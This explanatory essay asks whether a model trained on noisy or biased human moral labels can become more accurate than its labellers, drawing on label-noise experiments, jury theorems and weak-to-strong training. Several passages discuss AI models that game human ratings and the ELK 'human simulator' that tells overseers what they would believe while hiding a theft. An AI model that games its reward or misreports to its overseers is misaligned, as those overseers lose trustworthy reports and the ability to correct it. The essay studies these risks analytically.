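# Can a learner correct its teachers' moral errors? The evidence from label noise and weak-to-strong training

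## The argument and the ideas it rests on

AI systems learn to answer moral questions partly from human verdicts. People read a description of an act and mark it as wrong or not wrong, and training adjusts a neural network until its answers resemble theirs. A human verdict used as a training target is a moral label. People make moral mistakes, so some moral labels are presumably mistaken, and a network trained on them may repeat the mistakes, make them worse or avoid some of them.

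Results from outside ethics give some reason to hope that a learner can correct its teachers' moral errors. In image recognition, researchers have replaced most of the labels in a training set with wrong ones and still trained accurate networks. Other researchers have trained a large language model on the answers of a smaller, less capable one, and the large model became more accurate than the small one.

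1. Neural networks trained on partly wrong labels can be more accurate than the labels.
2. Strong models trained on the answers of weaker models can be more accurate than the weaker models.
3. Human moral judgments are partly wrong labels, and humans who train a more capable model stand to it roughly as the weaker model stands to the stronger one.
4. So a model trained on human moral judgments can be more accurate about morality than the humans who made them.

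The argument has a gap. The experiments behind the first two premises show that networks can be more accurate than their training labels when those labels are wrong in certain ways. The conclusion follows only if moral labels are wrong in those same ways, but the third premise is only that they are wrong. Most of the dispute is about how to fill this gap.

### How a network learns from labels

In supervised training, a network receives an input (a photograph, a short story about a stolen bicycle) and produces a probability for each possible answer. A loss function measures how far that output is from the label. Gradient descent then changes the network's weights slightly to reduce that distance, and repeats this over many examples. The procedure uses only the labels, so if the label on the bicycle story is mistaken, training pushes the network towards the mistaken answer just as hard as it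 would have pushed towards the right one. A network can therefore improve on its labels only where it fails to fit some of them, or where it fits them with a rule that gives better answers on new cases.

Large language models learn a great deal before developers train them on any such labels. Developers first pretrain them to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, which requires no human verdicts. That text includes court judgments, novels, advice columns and a good deal of moral philosophy. Developers then fine-tune the same network on a much smaller set of labelled examples. Pretraining matters for the inference because a network that starts from random weights can learn only from the inputs and the labels, while a pretrained one may have acquired something like a notion of cruelty before it is trained on any moral labels.

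Weak-to-strong experiments rely on this. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, explained in his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that researchers would like to study humans supervising a superhuman model but cannot yet, so they have a small model supervise a large one. The small model is the weak supervisor and the large pretrained model is the strong student.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method in the title of Leike's talk, people rate or compare a model's outputs. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those judgments, and developers then tune the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a supervised learner whose labels are human judgments, so anything true of wrong labels in general applies directly to it.

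### Where the argument comes from

Zack Davis posed the label-noise half of the inference as a question in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between two fictional characters. Doomimir is certain that present methods of building AI will end in catastrophe, while Simplicia suspects that they may work better than he thinks. She cites a finding that a network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, can still perform well with twenty noisy labels for every correct one, provided that the correct label is slightly more common than the most common wrong one. The finding comes from *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), which explains it partly by the way noisy labels "roughly cancel out" during training and leave a small signal behind. Simplicia asks why, if networks behave this way, biased human ratings should reduce performance by more than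 a little.

She asks only why the damage should be large, which is a weaker point than the inference. She never suggests that the model would end up wiser than its raters. She also grants part of Doomimir's case, that systematic error in human ratings plausibly favours a model that games the training process over one that behaves correctly. She finds this convincing "as philosophy" but does not know how to reconcile it with the experiment. She suggests that both results may be possible for different kinds of system.

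Her other piece of evidence concerns clock arithmetic, in which 10 plus 8 makes 6. Researchers trained a small network on some of the possible sums, and it found a general method that also got the remaining sums right. Many other functions fit the training sums but fail on the rest, yet training found the intended one. Doomimir replies that this happens with a well-posed mathematical problem that has a consistent solution, but will not happen with "goodness". Simplicia asks whether he has empirical evidence. He says he does, and the play ends after a mail carrier rings the doorbell.

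Other writers have expressed related hopes, mostly more cautiously than the four-step version suggests. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike described an extreme case in which developers collect some human feedback, do nothing else and hope that the model "really, deeply groks human values from the few preferences I got". He expected many in the audience to be sceptical, as he said he had been, and wanted somebody to run the experiment. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post, aims for neural networks that generalize ethical judgments "as well as some humans do". That is a lower bar than correcting humans in general, although a model that judged as well as the best humans would still correct the others. Leike's phrase allows for more correction, because a model that had grasped human values might disagree with some human verdicts that conflict with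 those values.

### Random, systematic and shared error

Simplicia's question moves from "noisy" labels to "biased" ratings within two sentences, and these are different things.

A random error, or label noise, is a wrong label that nobody could predict from the case. For example, a tired rater reads about a man who finds a wallet and keeps the cash, means to click "wrong" and clicks "not wrong". Nothing in the story made the slip likely, and another rater, or the same rater the next morning, would probably have got it right. Over many labels, such slips tend to offset each other.

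A systematic error is a wrong label that one could predict from features of the case. For example, a teacher might judge the same lie more leniently when a pupil she likes tells it. Anyone who knows her favourites can predict where her judgments will be wrong, and asking her again will not help. Asking other teachers might, since they have different favourites and will usually outvote her.

A shared error is a systematic error that most labellers make on the same cases. Suppose nearly everybody in a town regards hitting a child for breaking a plate as ordinary discipline. Nearly every label on a story about it will then be "not wrong". If that verdict is mistaken, so is the majority label, and hiring more labellers from the same town will only make it look more reliable.

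The condition attached to the digit experiment is that the correct label must be more common than any single wrong one. For a question with two possible answers, this means that the majority label must be right. The tired rater's slip is compatible with this condition, and so is the teacher's favouritism if the staff is large enough. The broken plate violates it, because in that case the majority label is wrong by definition.

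### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky had already written what many readers take to be Doomimir's missing answer. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. His *AGI ruin* (2022) gives 43 reasons for expecting artificial general intelligence to be lethal, and the twentieth is about human raters. In the version on MIRI's site, he writes that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so a system that learns faithfully from their feedback learns an inaccurate description of what they want.

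Training favours whatever predicts the ratings best. When raters make systematic errors, a predictor that includes those errors will match more of their ratings than one that leaves them out. A weak learner might miss the pattern in the errors, but a strong one will find and reproduce it, so on this account greater capability makes the problem worse. The second premise of the inference, by contrast, treats the student's greater capability as the reason it can do better than its supervisor.

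Item 20 also claims that an AI which perfectly maximized human ratings would kill the raters. In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a written exchange with a more pessimistic interlocutor, Eli Tyre said he could not see why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. The interlocutor objected to the word "bias" because it suggests that the data are nearly right. In his view, human ratings are in many situations nowhere near what people actually want. For example, queues may fill 95 per cent of a day at a theme park but only about 30 per cent of the memory of it, and people misjudge how much a long commute will wear them down. He argued that an approximation does no great harm if it is roughly right everywhere, but becomes dangerous where it is wildly wrong and a powerful system is optimizing for it.

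He also conceded that item 20, taken alone, is compatible with a model that learns from labelled examples of happy and unhappy people and then works well when asked for more examples of happy people. The lethal outcome requires a system that optimizes hard for the ratings themselves. A reader can therefore accept that good predictors copy predictable errors and remain undecided about extinction. Only the claim about copying bears on whether a learner can correct its teachers.

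### Learning the concept or learning the labeller

This disagreement rests on the distinction between learning the concept that the labeller meant to apply and learning to predict what the labeller will write down. A network might learn either from the same labels.

Paul Christiano, who later founded the Alignment Research Center, drew the distinction in a 2015 essay, "Two Kinds of Generalization". He imagined two systems that label videos. The first reasons about the person who supplies the labels and outputs whatever that person would say. The second uses a model of the world similar to the person's to work out what the video shows. The two agree on ordinary videos of apples but disagree on a video that consists of a written offer of $100 to anybody who classifies it as an apple. The first system may answer "apple", since a person might take the money. Christiano thought that a search for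 the shortest program that fits the labels would tend to find the first system, and a search for the smallest circuit the second. Gradient descent on a pretrained network is not quite the same as either search, which is one reason the question remains open.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, made the idea more precise. Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the AI predicts what the security camera will show, and another, the reporter, answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. Humans train the reporter on simple scenes where they are sure of the answer. Two different kinds of reporter would do well in this training. The "direct translator" translates the AI's own model of what is happening in the vault into human terms. The "human simulator" gives the answer a person would believe after watching the video. If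 a thief fools the camera, the direct translator reports the theft, but the human simulator reports that all is well.

On scenes where the trainers make no mistakes, both reporters have the same loss, so training favours neither. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, written for lay readers, makes the same point about language models. Training one on a flawless list of answers does not favour telling the truth over telling questioners what they believe. But if the human ever makes a mistake, Christiano and colleagues wrote, the learning process will favour the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake.

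That last statement needs a qualification before it applies to moral labels. Wrong labels push a network away from the intended concept and towards the labeller's judgments only if the errors follow a pattern the network can learn. Suppose that raters judge 1,000 stories about theft. In 100 of them a starving man with a foreign-sounding name takes bread, and the raters condemn him every time, though they excuse the same act when the name is familiar. A network that has learned the intended concept ignores the name, so its answers differ from 100 of the labels. A network that has learned the raters' judgments, including their prejudice, matches every label, so training will favour it. If the 100 errors were instead scattered at random over the 1,000 stories, nothing in a story would indicate that its label was wrong. A network that had learned the raters' habits would then fail to match those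 100 labels too, and it could do better only by memorizing individual stories, which would not help with new ones.

It is less clear how strong that push is in practice. Christiano and colleagues only needed to show that the human simulator *could* emerge, because they were looking for training methods that work even in the worst case. They also chose questions that, unlike moral ones, pose no philosophical difficulty, such as whether the diamond is on the pedestal. Tyre raised a different doubt. He suggested that early in training a network has no detailed model of the rating process, and would much more easily find a plain rule such as "don't hurt the humans". His interlocutor agreed that the network would probably acquire a human-like concept of happiness, and thought it could do so from unlabelled data alone, but still expected the system to end up aiming at the ratings, because following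 them earns more reward wherever they differ from the concept during training.

If the labels contain a shared error, a network that avoids it must get the right answer from somewhere other than the labels on those cases. It could draw on what it learned in pretraining, labels on similar cases where people judge better, or a built-in tendency towards simple rules that happens to favour the right answer. Yudkowsky doubts that values have any such outside source of correction. In item 21 on the MIRI page, he argues that reality "hits back" against a wrong factual belief because the belief leads to wrong predictions, but that nothing comparable corrects a set of goals that fits the training cases and goes wrong elsewhere. Pretraining might provide such a correction, because it includes a great deal of writing in which people argue each other out of moral mistakes, but it also includes writing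 that makes those mistakes.

### What "better than the teachers" can mean

The conclusion of the inference is that a model can be more accurate about morality than the humans who trained it. This can mean several things, some much easier to achieve than others.

The model may be better than a single labeller. If three people judge ten cases and each makes one mistake, on a different case, each scores nine out of ten, but a majority vote gets all ten right. A model that reproduces the majority label therefore outscores each of its teachers without containing any moral insight that the group lacked. This improvement is useful because it makes judgments steadier, and it is fairly easy to test.

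Beating the majority label is harder. If all three people mislabel the same case, the majority vote gets nine of the ten cases right, and a model can get all ten right only by contradicting everyone who taught it. AI would have to do at least this to correct the moral errors of a whole society. To show that a model has done it, a researcher needs to score the model against reference labels from a source other than the majority, such as specialists or a panel given more time and information. Those labels may also be wrong, but without them she can't distinguish a model that has corrected its teachers' error from one that has made a mistake of its own.

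Finally, the model may be better than what the labellers would say on reflection. People often change their verdicts when they learn more facts or notice that they judged a similar case differently last week. A model that gives the revised verdict from the start corrects them by their own standards and improves on the majority label. It would surpass their reflective verdict only if it were right where they would still disagree with it after all the thinking they could do. No dataset contains labels of that kind. In item 24, Yudkowsky considers an AI that wants what people "extrapolated-want", roughly what they would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and judges even that to be out of reach for a first attempt. He was writing about matching human reflection, and surpassing it would require more.

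Calling a moral label an error assumes a standard by which a sincere verdict can be wrong. For moral realists, that standard is moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks. Anti-realists deny that such facts exist, but they can use the verdict the person would reach with full information and in keeping with her own principles. On this anti-realist view, a model could match the verdict the labellers would reach under those conditions but could never surpass it, because that verdict is the standard.

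## Theory: when wrong labels cancel and when they do not

In the digit experiment, the correct label had to be more common than any single wrong one. This condition follows from how a classifier handles conflicting labels on similar cases.

### The most common label

If 100 stories are so alike that the network cannot tell them apart, it has to give them all the same probability s of being "wrong". Suppose labellers marked 70 of them "wrong" and 30 "not wrong". The usual loss for one story is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the actual label, so the average loss is −0.7 ln s − 0.3 ln(1−s). It is lowest at s = 0.7, where 0.7/s equals 0.3/(1−s). An output of 0.99 would more than double the loss. Training therefore pushes the output towards the frequency of each label.

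Developers usually turn a probability into a verdict by taking the most probable answer, which here is "wrong" for all 100 stories. If all 100 acts really were wrong, 30 of the labels were mistaken, and the verdicts repeat none of those mistakes. But if 70 of the labels had been "not wrong", the verdict would have been "not wrong" for all 100 stories, regardless of whether the acts were wrong.

This idealized result assumes enough data and a learner flexible enough to fit any pattern in the labels. (A student that cannot express its teacher's mistakes may drop some of them, but for a different reason.) It also assumes that training stops before the learner memorizes individual labels. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) sorted a standard set of small photographs into "animal" and "object", relabelled 30 per cent of the cats as "object", and trained a network until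 it fitted every training label. On new photographs, the network called roughly 30 per cent of cats objects and got most other animals right. Although most cats were still labelled "animal" in training, the network behaved as though it drew its answers at random from the labels it had seen, and a network that does this copies its teachers' errors at roughly the rate they made them.

One way around this is to use the noisy labels to train only a small part of the model. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) took features from a network pretrained without the noisy labels and used those labels only to fit a linear classifier on top. The classifier's accuracy barely fell as they added noise, while a network trained from start to finish on the same labels got steadily worse.

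### Error rates that do not depend on the case

In the simplest model, symmetric noise, each label is wrong with probability α, whatever the case, and the errors are spread evenly over the other K−1 of K possible answers. The correct label then appears with probability 1−α and each wrong one with probability α/(K−1), so the correct label is the most common as long as α is below (K−1)/K. That limit is one half for a yes/no verdict and 90 per cent for ten digits. At 85 per cent noise, the correct digit gets 15 per cent of the labels and each wrong digit about 9 per cent.

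Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that neural networks reach this limit if their estimated probabilities converge on the true label frequencies as the data grow. Their proof also covers cases whose right answer is uncertain. If an answer is correct with probability p, it appears as a label with probability α/(K−1) + (1 − α − α/(K−1))p. Below the limit, the number multiplying p is positive, so noise brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. The learner does not need to know α. When the team trained image networks on two standard datasets, accuracy fell very slowly until the noise came close to the limit. Zhu and colleagues point out that the collapse at the limit is abrupt because the correct label loses its lead on every case at once.

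Under class-dependent noise, the error rate depends on the true answer. Raters who dislike condemning people might label 40 per cent of wrong acts "not wrong" but mislabel only 10 per cent of permissible ones. If every story has a definite right answer, the most common label is still correct, since both rates are below one half. But it can be incorrect when a story leaves the answer open. Suppose a story about a borrowed bicycle omits whether the owner agreed, and 60 per cent of such borrowings are wrong. The share of "wrong" labels is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.40, so the most common label is "not wrong" even though most such borrowings are wrong.

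Anyone who knows the two error rates can correct for them. The formula in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) subtracts the error rate for permissible acts from the observed share of "wrong" labels, then divides by one minus both error rates. If the observed share is 0.40 and the error rates are 0.40 for wrong acts and 0.10 for permissible ones, the corrected share is (0.40 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.40 − 0.10) = 0.6. Without the rates, this correction is usually impossible. Bakshi and Maity (2023) proved in *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* that the labels determine the right classifier only when there are two possible answers and both are equally common. Even then, the developer has to know that they are equally common, which noisy labels cannot establish. For moral stories, she would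 need to know what share of the acts are really wrong.

She might estimate the rates from anchor points, which are cases whose answer is beyond doubt. If raters mark gratuitous torture "not wrong" 2 per cent of the time, she could take 2 per cent as their error rate for all wrong acts. This works only if raters are as reliable about white lies as about torture. Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, cite evidence that real datasets violate this sort of assumption, and moral labels probably violate it too.

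### Error rates that depend on the case

Some cases are harder to label than others. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which doctors misread more often than a sharp one. Menon and colleagues showed that the most common label is still correct in every case if the error rate, though it varies from case to case, is the same for both true answers and always stays below one half. So even a systematic error can cancel. If 45 per cent of raters excuse a lie because the liar is charming, the other 55 per cent still outvote them.

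Error rates near one half make learning harder. Menon and colleagues proved that when a learner falls short of the best possible accuracy on the noisy labels, its shortfall on the true labels is at most 1/(1−2ρ) times as large, where ρ is the highest error rate on any case. This multiplier is 5 at a 40 per cent error rate and 50 at 49 per cent. Their result also applies only when the learner judges an act wrong if the chance that it is wrong exceeds one half. Suppose a developer instead wants a warning whenever that chance exceeds 20 per cent. She should set the threshold at 20 per cent if the labels are perfect, but at 38 per cent if they have a 30 per cent error rate. Because the right threshold depends on the error rate, she would have to know that rate for each case.

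Where the error rate passes one half, the most common label is wrong, as in the shared error of the broken-plate example. Zhu and colleagues measured how much usable signal the labels carry on each case. For a yes/no question with a definite answer, the signal is the share of correct labels minus one half, divided by one half, or zero if half or fewer are correct. It is 0.4 when 70 per cent of labels are right and zero when 35 per cent are. They proved that when a fraction ε of cases may have no signal, no method that uses only the noisy labels can guarantee an excess error below ε/2 on every such problem, however much data it has. A learner that knew which cases were bad and tossed a coin on them would get the same ε/2. Ignoring the noise gives an excess error of at most ε in the long run. Im and Grigas also found a lower limit proportional to the amount of noise, and concluded that a learner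 needs either some clean labels or strong assumptions to get below it.

Zhu and colleagues used a version of a photograph dataset in which about 40 per cent of the human labels are wrong. They estimated that the most probable label was wrong on at most 4 per cent of images, so the floor on error was low. Their linear classifier reached 95.7 per cent accuracy. The labellers evidently made many mistakes but seldom made the same one on a given image.

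Even when the signal is zero, the labels can contain some trace of the truth. Suppose a town is more divided than the one in the broken-plate example, and 35 per cent of its labels on hitting the child are "wrong" while 65 per cent are "not wrong". Suppose we also know that these raters condemn a permissible act of this kind 10 per cent of the time and excuse a wrong one 65 per cent of the time. The correction formula then gives (0.35 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.65 − 0.10) = 1, so the act is certainly wrong, although most labels say otherwise. But we would see the same labels if the act were permissible and the raters condemned permissible acts of this kind 35 per cent of the time. The dissenting labels are therefore evidence only to someone who already knows the raters' error rates, which can't be learned from the labels themselves.

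Methods for correcting case-dependent errors use some form of such knowledge. *Learning with Bounded Instance- and Label-dependent Label Noise* (2017) proposes training on "distilled" examples, whose labels match the best answer under clean data. A learner converges on the right classifier if it trains on enough of these examples and they cover the whole range of cases. According to Im and Grigas, the method assumes an upper limit on the error rates and uses human experts to clean some of the labels. To correct a shared moral error, the experts would have to supply correct verdicts on the cases that most people get wrong.

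### A worked example

Suppose every story has a right answer and labellers judge each story independently. On 80 per cent of the stories, which I will call ordinary, each labeller is right with probability 0.7. On the other 20 per cent, the misjudged stories, most people make the same mistake and each labeller is right with probability 0.35.

A single labeller scores 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.63. A learner that gives the most common label is always right on ordinary stories and always wrong on misjudged ones, so it scores 0.80. It beats its teachers by 17 percentage points without correcting any of their shared errors. It gains 24 points by avoiding the labellers' slips on ordinary stories, and loses 7 on the misjudged ones because it never gives the correct label that 35 per cent of labellers chose.

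A developer whose reference labels were majority labels would see none of this. The learner would score 100 per cent against those labels. A single labeller would score 69 per cent, because her mistakes are marked correct when the majority shares them. The learner would therefore appear to be 31 points better than a single labeller, with no errors left to fix.

We also cannot infer much about the errors teachers share from the fact that a learner beats the average teacher. With these probabilities, the learner would outscore a single labeller even if misjudged stories made up 46 per cent of the total.

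Collecting more labels does not help with the misjudged stories either. The table gives the chance that the majority of a panel is right:

| Labels per story | Ordinary stories | Misjudged stories | All stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 35.0% | 63.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 28.2% | 68.4% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 14.9% | 76.7% |
| 51 | 99.9% | 1.4% | 80.2% |
| 101 | 100.0% | 0.1% | 80.0% |

Adding labels makes the panel's verdict more predictable, which makes it more likely to be wrong on misjudged stories. Overall accuracy falls slightly between 51 and 101 labels per story because the smaller panel still occasionally gets misjudged stories right by chance. A learner pools labels across similar stories, so giving it more stories of the same kinds has much the same effect as giving it more labels per story. A network that reproduced label frequencies, like the one trained on mislabelled cats, would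 stay at 63 per cent accuracy however many labels it received.

### Juries and correlated judges

The Marquis de Condorcet's 1785 jury theorem gives conditions under which individual errors cancel in a majority vote between two answers. If all voters have the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and their errors are independent, then the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its accuracy approaches certainty. For the same reason, one half is also the noise limit for a yes/no label. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* describes an extension to more than two options, in which voters need only be more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one.

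The labellers in the worked example are each right 63 per cent of the time. A majority of 101 independent voters of that quality would be right more than 99 per cent of the time, but the example's majority levels off at 80 per cent because the labellers' errors are not independent. When one labeller gets a story wrong, the story is more likely to be a misjudged one, so the chance that a second labeller also errs rises from 37 to 42 per cent, even though neither copied the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists several common causes of such correlations, including shared evidence, shared concepts and a hot room, none of which secret voting would remove.

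Considering each story separately, as the example does, restores independence, but the labellers are then no longer competent on every story. Dietrich and Spiekermann think that realistic decisions almost always involve this trade-off, and they reject the idea that huge groups are infallible. Their theorem uses a weaker condition. Voters must be, say, 65 per cent reliable at least as often as they are 35 per cent reliable, and the same must hold for every pair of reliabilities equally far above and below 50 per cent. Majority accuracy then rises with group size but levels off below certainty, unless voters are competent on every problem. In the worked example, accuracy can dip as the group grows because the labellers fail even this weaker condition: they are 35 per cent reliable on a fifth of the stories and never 65 per cent reliable.

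Direct influence can also make majorities less reliable. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe a model in which voters, each right with probability p on their own, sometimes follow an opinion leader instead. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only if she ignores him and judges correctly herself. The majority's chance of being right therefore approaches certainty as the group grows only if each voter's probability of following him is below 1 − 1/(2p), or about 29 per cent for voters who are right 70 per cent of the time. A mistaken example in the labelling instructions could influence labellers in the same way.

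Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources provides as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. In the simplest case, n judgments vary equally and every pair has correlation r, so the variance of their average is (1 + (n−1)r)/n times that of a single judgment. For m independent judgments the factor is 1/m. Setting the two equal gives m = n/(1 + (n−1)r), which never exceeds 1/r. At a correlation of 0.2, 100 judges are equivalent to 4.8 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to just under 5.

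In the worked example, the correlation between two labellers' correctness is about 0.08, so averaging the labels of any number of them is at most about as precise as averaging those of 12 independent labellers. That limit is for averages, but it roughly holds for majority votes here too. Eleven independent labellers who are each right 63 per cent of the time produce a correct majority 82 per cent of the time, close to the 80 per cent ceiling for the correlated labellers. A correlation this small would be easy to overlook in a table of how often labellers agree.

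Correlated errors also make unanimity weaker evidence that a label is right. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports a simulation of 14 advisers, each right 70 per cent of the time. If the simulated advisers were independent, all 14 would be wrong about once in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 between the hidden variables that determined whether each adviser was right, this happened about once in 2,000 questions, and with a correlation of 0.5, about once in 67. A developer who tries to clean her data by keeping only the stories on which all labellers agree will keep any errors that all of them make.

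### Labels from several groups

This changes if the labels come from groups that make different mistakes. For a given story, the share of correct labels in the pool is the average of each group's share, weighted by how many labels the group supplies. With many labels per story, the most common label is right whenever that average is above one half.

Suppose that three equally large groups each misjudge a different 20 per cent of the stories, with the same probabilities as before. A learner trained on one group's labels scores 80 per cent. If the three groups' labels are pooled, the share of correct labels on a story that one group misjudges is (0.35 + 0.7 + 0.7)/3, or about 58 per cent. On a story that no group misjudges, it is 70 per cent. The most common label is therefore right on every story, and a learner trained on the pool scores 100 per cent. By learning from the other groups' labels,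 it has corrected an error that most members of one group share. If two of the three groups misjudge the same story, the share of correct labels falls to 47 per cent and the learner repeats the error.

The pooled label also depends on the share of labels each group supplies. With two groups, one of which misjudges a story, the pooled label is right only while that group supplies less than 57 per cent of the labels. If its members are right only 10 per cent of the time on that story, the limit drops to a third. A fairly small group can therefore make the pooled label wrong if it is nearly unanimous and the others are divided. Hiring twice as many labellers from whichever group is cheapest may turn a correct majority label into a wrong one.

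With only a few labels per story, the labellers' average accuracy no longer determines how often the majority is right. *More, better or different?* (2024) recounts a theorem by Wassily Hoeffding on how best to compose a jury of given average competence. If three jurors are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right 78 per cent of the time. If two jurors are always right and the third is right 10 per cent of the time, the average is the same but the majority is always right.

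A developer who knew which labellers to trust could do better than a plain vote. Dietrich and Spiekermann report that the best voting rule weights people by their competence and gives negative weight to those who are wrong more often than right. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) shows that when voters are independent, weights that correlate well enough with competence are sufficient to make the theorem hold. But competence is hard to measure without an outside standard. If the developer scores labellers by how often they agree with the majority, she gives the most weight to people who share the majority's mistakes.

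How much people's moral errors differ between groups is an empirical question. If every group judges a story correctly less than half the time, the pooled majority will be wrong whatever the mix of groups.

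## Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels

Experimenters who corrupt labels on purpose know which ones are wrong, so they can check whether a network has learned the errors. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, the source of the digit result that Simplicia cites, David Rolnick, Andreas Veit and two colleagues kept all the labels in a correctly labelled set of images and added a fixed number of randomly labelled examples for each image. They then tested the trained networks on new, correctly labelled images.

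Besides MNIST, the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and trucks, and ImageNet, a set of larger photographs in a thousand categories. For each dataset, the table gives the heaviest noise tested and how common the correct label and each wrong label were at that level.

| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Share of labels that are correct | Share for each wrong answer | Accuracy of the best network |
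|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% (top five) |

The ImageNet figure counts an answer as right if the correct category is among the network's five most probable ones.

A dataset with 100 random labels for every clean one contains more correct labels than that ratio suggests. A digit drawn at random is correct one time in ten, so the 100 random labels include about ten correct ones. With the clean label, about 11 of the 101 labels are correct, where pure chance would give 10.1, and each wrong digit gets about ten. On a yes/no question, about 50 of the 100 random labels would be correct, for a total of about 51 right and 50 wrong. For moral verdicts, then, the experiment corresponds to raters who are right slightly more than half the time, rather than raters who are nearly always wrong.

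Larger networks lost less accuracy to label noise. With 100 random labels per clean one, a perceptron, which has no hidden layers, fell to 40 per cent accuracy on MNIST, while a four-layer convolutional network reached the 91 per cent in the table. On CIFAR-10, a network with 101 layers lost accuracy more slowly than networks with four or six. The experiments do not show why, because the networks differed in design as well as size. One likely reason is that convolutional networks apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole image, so they treat a 7 drawn slightly to the left much like a 7 in the middle. This lets them pool labels from more images, which averages out random errors. On Yudkowsky's account, a stronger learner copies its raters' errors more faithfully, but the errors here followed no pattern in the images that a network could learn to copy.

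### Why more noise requires more clean labels

The networks needed a minimum number of clean labels, and that number rose with the noise. To reach 90 per cent accuracy on MNIST, a convolutional network needed about 2,000 clean labels with ten random labels per clean one, and about 10,000 with fifty. The training set therefore had to grow from about 22,000 examples to about 510,000. Beyond the minimum, extra data improved accuracy very little.

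A simple calculation shows why. Suppose a group of very similar images has 10 clean labels and 1,000 random ones. The correct digit should get about 110 labels and each wrong digit about 100, but the gap between any two digits has a standard deviation of about 14. Each of the nine wrong digits therefore has roughly a one in four chance of overtaking the correct one. With 1,000 clean labels and 100,000 random ones, the expected lead is 1,000 and the standard deviation only about 140, so the correct digit will almost certainly stay ahead. The lead grows in proportion to the amount of data, while the chance variation grows with its square root. By this reasoning, the number of clean labels needed should rise in proportion to the noise ratio, and Rolnick's team measured a slightly faster rise.

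The researchers kept every clean label, which made their experiments easier than most real situations. In earlier studies, more noise also meant fewer correct labels, and the researchers found that losing correct labels does more damage than gaining noisy ones. A developer who can afford 10,000 moral labels faces the same conditions as the earlier studies, since each mistaken label replaces a correct one.

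The team also studied how the noise affects training. A network usually learns from a batch of examples at a time, averaging the adjustments computed from each one. The adjustments from random labels roughly cancel, so larger batches should help, and they did when the team varied the batch size from 32 to 256.

They then simulated an infinitely large batch. They replaced the noisy labels with a loss function that has the same average effect:

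loss = −ln(probability of the correct digit) − α × (average of ln(probability) over all ten digits)

Here α is the number of random labels per clean one. The first term pushes the network towards the correct digit. The second pushes it to spread its probability equally over all ten digits, which makes it less confident without favouring any wrong digit. In this simulation accuracy did not fall as α increased, which suggests that the drop in accuracy in ordinary training came from chance variation in a finite set of labels. If the noise had favoured one wrong digit, the second term would have pushed the network towards that digit, and a larger batch would only have made the push steadier.

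### Noise that favours one wrong answer

People make some mistakes more often than others. Someone who misreads a 4 is more likely to take it for a 9 than a 0. In a second experiment, the team trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST with 20 noisy labels for every clean one and made some wrong digits more common than others.

With evenly spread noise at this level, the correct digit gets three labels in every 21 and each wrong digit gets two, so Simplicia's "twenty noisy labels for every correct one" means six wrong labels for every correct one. The team used a parameter, δ, to control how much more frequent the most common wrong digit was than the other wrong digits. At δ = 0 the noise was even, and at δ = 1 the most common wrong digit was as frequent as the correct one. The team tested three versions, in which the most common wrong digit was the one that networks most often confuse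 with the correct digit, the one they least often confuse with it, or one chosen at random.

Accuracy stayed close to its level under evenly spread noise until δ was nearly 1, then collapsed. The choice of wrong digit mattered little, although random choices did slightly more damage than confusable ones. Simplicia's condition that the correct label be slightly more common than any wrong one comes from this result.

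Even in this experiment, the chance of each wrong label depended only on the digit, so every 4 was equally likely to be labeled a 9, however it was written. Human raters would mostly mislabel the 4s that look like 9s, and a network could learn that pattern just as it could learn the raters' prejudice in the bread-theft example.

A learner can improve less on its teachers when more of their errors follow such a pattern. If 20 per cent of the labels on a set of stories are wrong at random, a learner that gives the most common label can reach 100 per cent accuracy. If half of the wrong labels fall on a recognizable kind of story that raters always misjudge, it reaches 90 per cent. If all of them do, it reaches 80 per cent, which is no better than its teachers. The digit experiments varied the amount of noise over a wide range, but not the share of errors that followed a pattern. The researchers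 also assumed that a random process, not an adversary, produced the bad labels, and they repeated that limit in their conclusion.

### The dispute over Yudkowsky's item 20

Commenters on *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* argued at length about the experiment with uneven noise. One commenter cited it as evidence against item 20, Yudkowsky's claim that a system which learns faithfully from raters will learn their predictable errors. The commenter thought the result showed at least that such errors are not an obvious cause of catastrophe.

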